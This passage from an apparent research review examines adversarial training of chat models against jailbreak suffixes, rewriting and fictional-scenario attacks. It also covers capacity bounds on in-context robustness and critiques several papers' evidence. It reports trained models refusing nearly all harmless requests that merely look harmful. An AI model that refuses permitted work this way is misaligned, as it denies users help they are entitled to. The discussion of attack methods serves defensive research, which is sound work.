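Experiments on real models give better evidence for training on short suffixes. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. With the gradient-based attack used in training, the correlation between the ratio and the attack success rate was above 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30%, even against the longest suffixes. Training the Vicuna model took 13.8 hours at that length, compared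 with 20.4 hours at 50 tokens.

The correlations don't confirm the square root itself. Attack success should rise with the attacker's suffix length and fall with the training length, so many other formulas, such as *M*_test/*M*_train, would also correlate with it. Testing the square root would require comparing how well the formulas fit.

The pattern was less consistent with other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the ratio didn't correlate significantly with the success of any of the four other suffix attacks, in some cases because training had already reduced their success almost to zero. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of a rewriting attack on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes only cut it to 55%. The success rate of an attack based on fictional scenarios fell from 76% to zero after training on 20-token suffixes. Training on suffixes can protect against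 other kinds of attack, but longer suffixes don't reliably improve that protection.

In these experiments, Fu and colleagues adjusted only the query and key maps during adversarial training. These maps determine the attention weights, so changing where the models attend was evidently enough to make them refuse many more attacked requests. Adjusting the same number of parameters in the feed-forward networks instead would show whether changing attention is especially effective.

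### Does capacity help a model tolerate misleading examples?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, also study linear attention and in-context learning, but their attacker changes which tasks the model faces. The distance ρ measures how far these tasks have moved from the expected ones. Capacity here means *m*, the length of the query and key vectors in each attention head. Their limit on the worst-case error is

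$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where *R*₀ is the error without an attack, *d* is the number of values in each input, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If the second term dominates, keeping the added error fixed lets ρ grow with √*m*. Doubling the length of the vectors would then let the model tolerate a shift about 1.4 times as large.

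The square-root rule can't hold for unlimited capacity, because the third term doesn't contain *m*. With 16 examples, *C*₂ at its stated value of 1/2 and a permitted error increase of 0.5, that term caps the guaranteed shift at 2, however large *m* becomes.

The derivation also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues first argue that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line with a penalty on large weights. Neither that formula nor their limit on its sensitivity contains *m*. The factor √(*d*/*m*) enters the proof later, through an assumption about how the model scales. The theory therefore shows what would follow if capacity reduced sensitivity at this rate, but doesn't prove that it does.

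They tested the idea on 21 pre-trained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by mislabelling some of the examples in each prompt. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still had 70% accuracy. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 7-billion one, at 0.60 against 0.57.

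These results only partly support the theory. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters doubled *m* from 64 to 128, but the share of wrong labels the model tolerated rose by a factor of about 1.16, not the predicted 1.4. The three larger models all have the same *m*, so the formula predicts no difference between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capacity also adds up across layers, which would explain why the 3-billion-parameter model, with 36 layers, did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, with 28. But in another family, a 24-layer model tolerated fewer wrong labels than a 12-layer one with the same *m*.

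It is also unclear whether the test measures robust learning. Once half the labels are wrong, the examples give no evidence about which label is right, so a model that still has 70% accuracy must be relying on what it learned in pre-training. The description of the experiment covers wrong-label shares only up to 0.5, so it isn't clear where the higher tolerances came from. Models with less than 70% accuracy on correct examples had almost no tolerance, but the 70% cutoff largely guarantees that result.

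### Lost ability and refusals of harmless requests

After adversarial training, a chat model may answer ordinary requests less well or refuse more harmless ones. The training loss that Fu and colleagues use shows how such refusals can arise:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing harmful requests under attack, and the second rewards it for answering ordinary requests well. α sets the balance between them. Unless the ordinary requests include some that merely look harmful, the loss does little to discourage the model from refusing every harmless request that looks harmful.

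All five models in these experiments answered ordinary requests less well after training. Their answers still beat those of Davinci003, an early OpenAI model, in close to half or more of the comparisons. Matching Davinci003 is a low standard for newer models, so each model's decline from its own starting point is more relevant.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input text, so generating attacks during training takes less computation. It can also do more damage to the model's abilities. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that the usual form needs extensive extra training on harmless data to restore lost ability. The paper proposes training on personality traits instead, with the same kind of perturbation but no harmful requests. The researchers still stopped at step 30 because the model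 began to lose ability after that. Early stopping was therefore used to protect the model's abilities, rather than its robustness as in image classifiers.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tested how often models refused harmless requests designed to look harmful. A model with latent adversarial training refused 99.6% of them, and one trained on personality traits refused 97.3%. Both models refused nearly every request, although the paper presents the difference as better calibration. We would need the same model's refusal rate before training to tell how much of this behaviour the training caused.

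The same paper describes the trait-trained model's ability as fully preserved, despite these refusals. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) separately measures resistance to attacks, refusals of harmless requests and general usefulness.

Classifiers and reward models seem to lose less performance when they are made robust. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. These models only output a label or a score, so they can't refuse difficult requests.

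There is only slight evidence that adversarial training harms ordinary performance less in larger models. Tamber and colleagues' combined training slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered texts in a reward model with 3 billion parameters, but at the same strength it raised accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8% in one with 8 billion. Both changes are small enough to be noise. Testing chat models of several sizes on harmless requests that look harmful, before and after the same adversarial training, would give a clearer answer.
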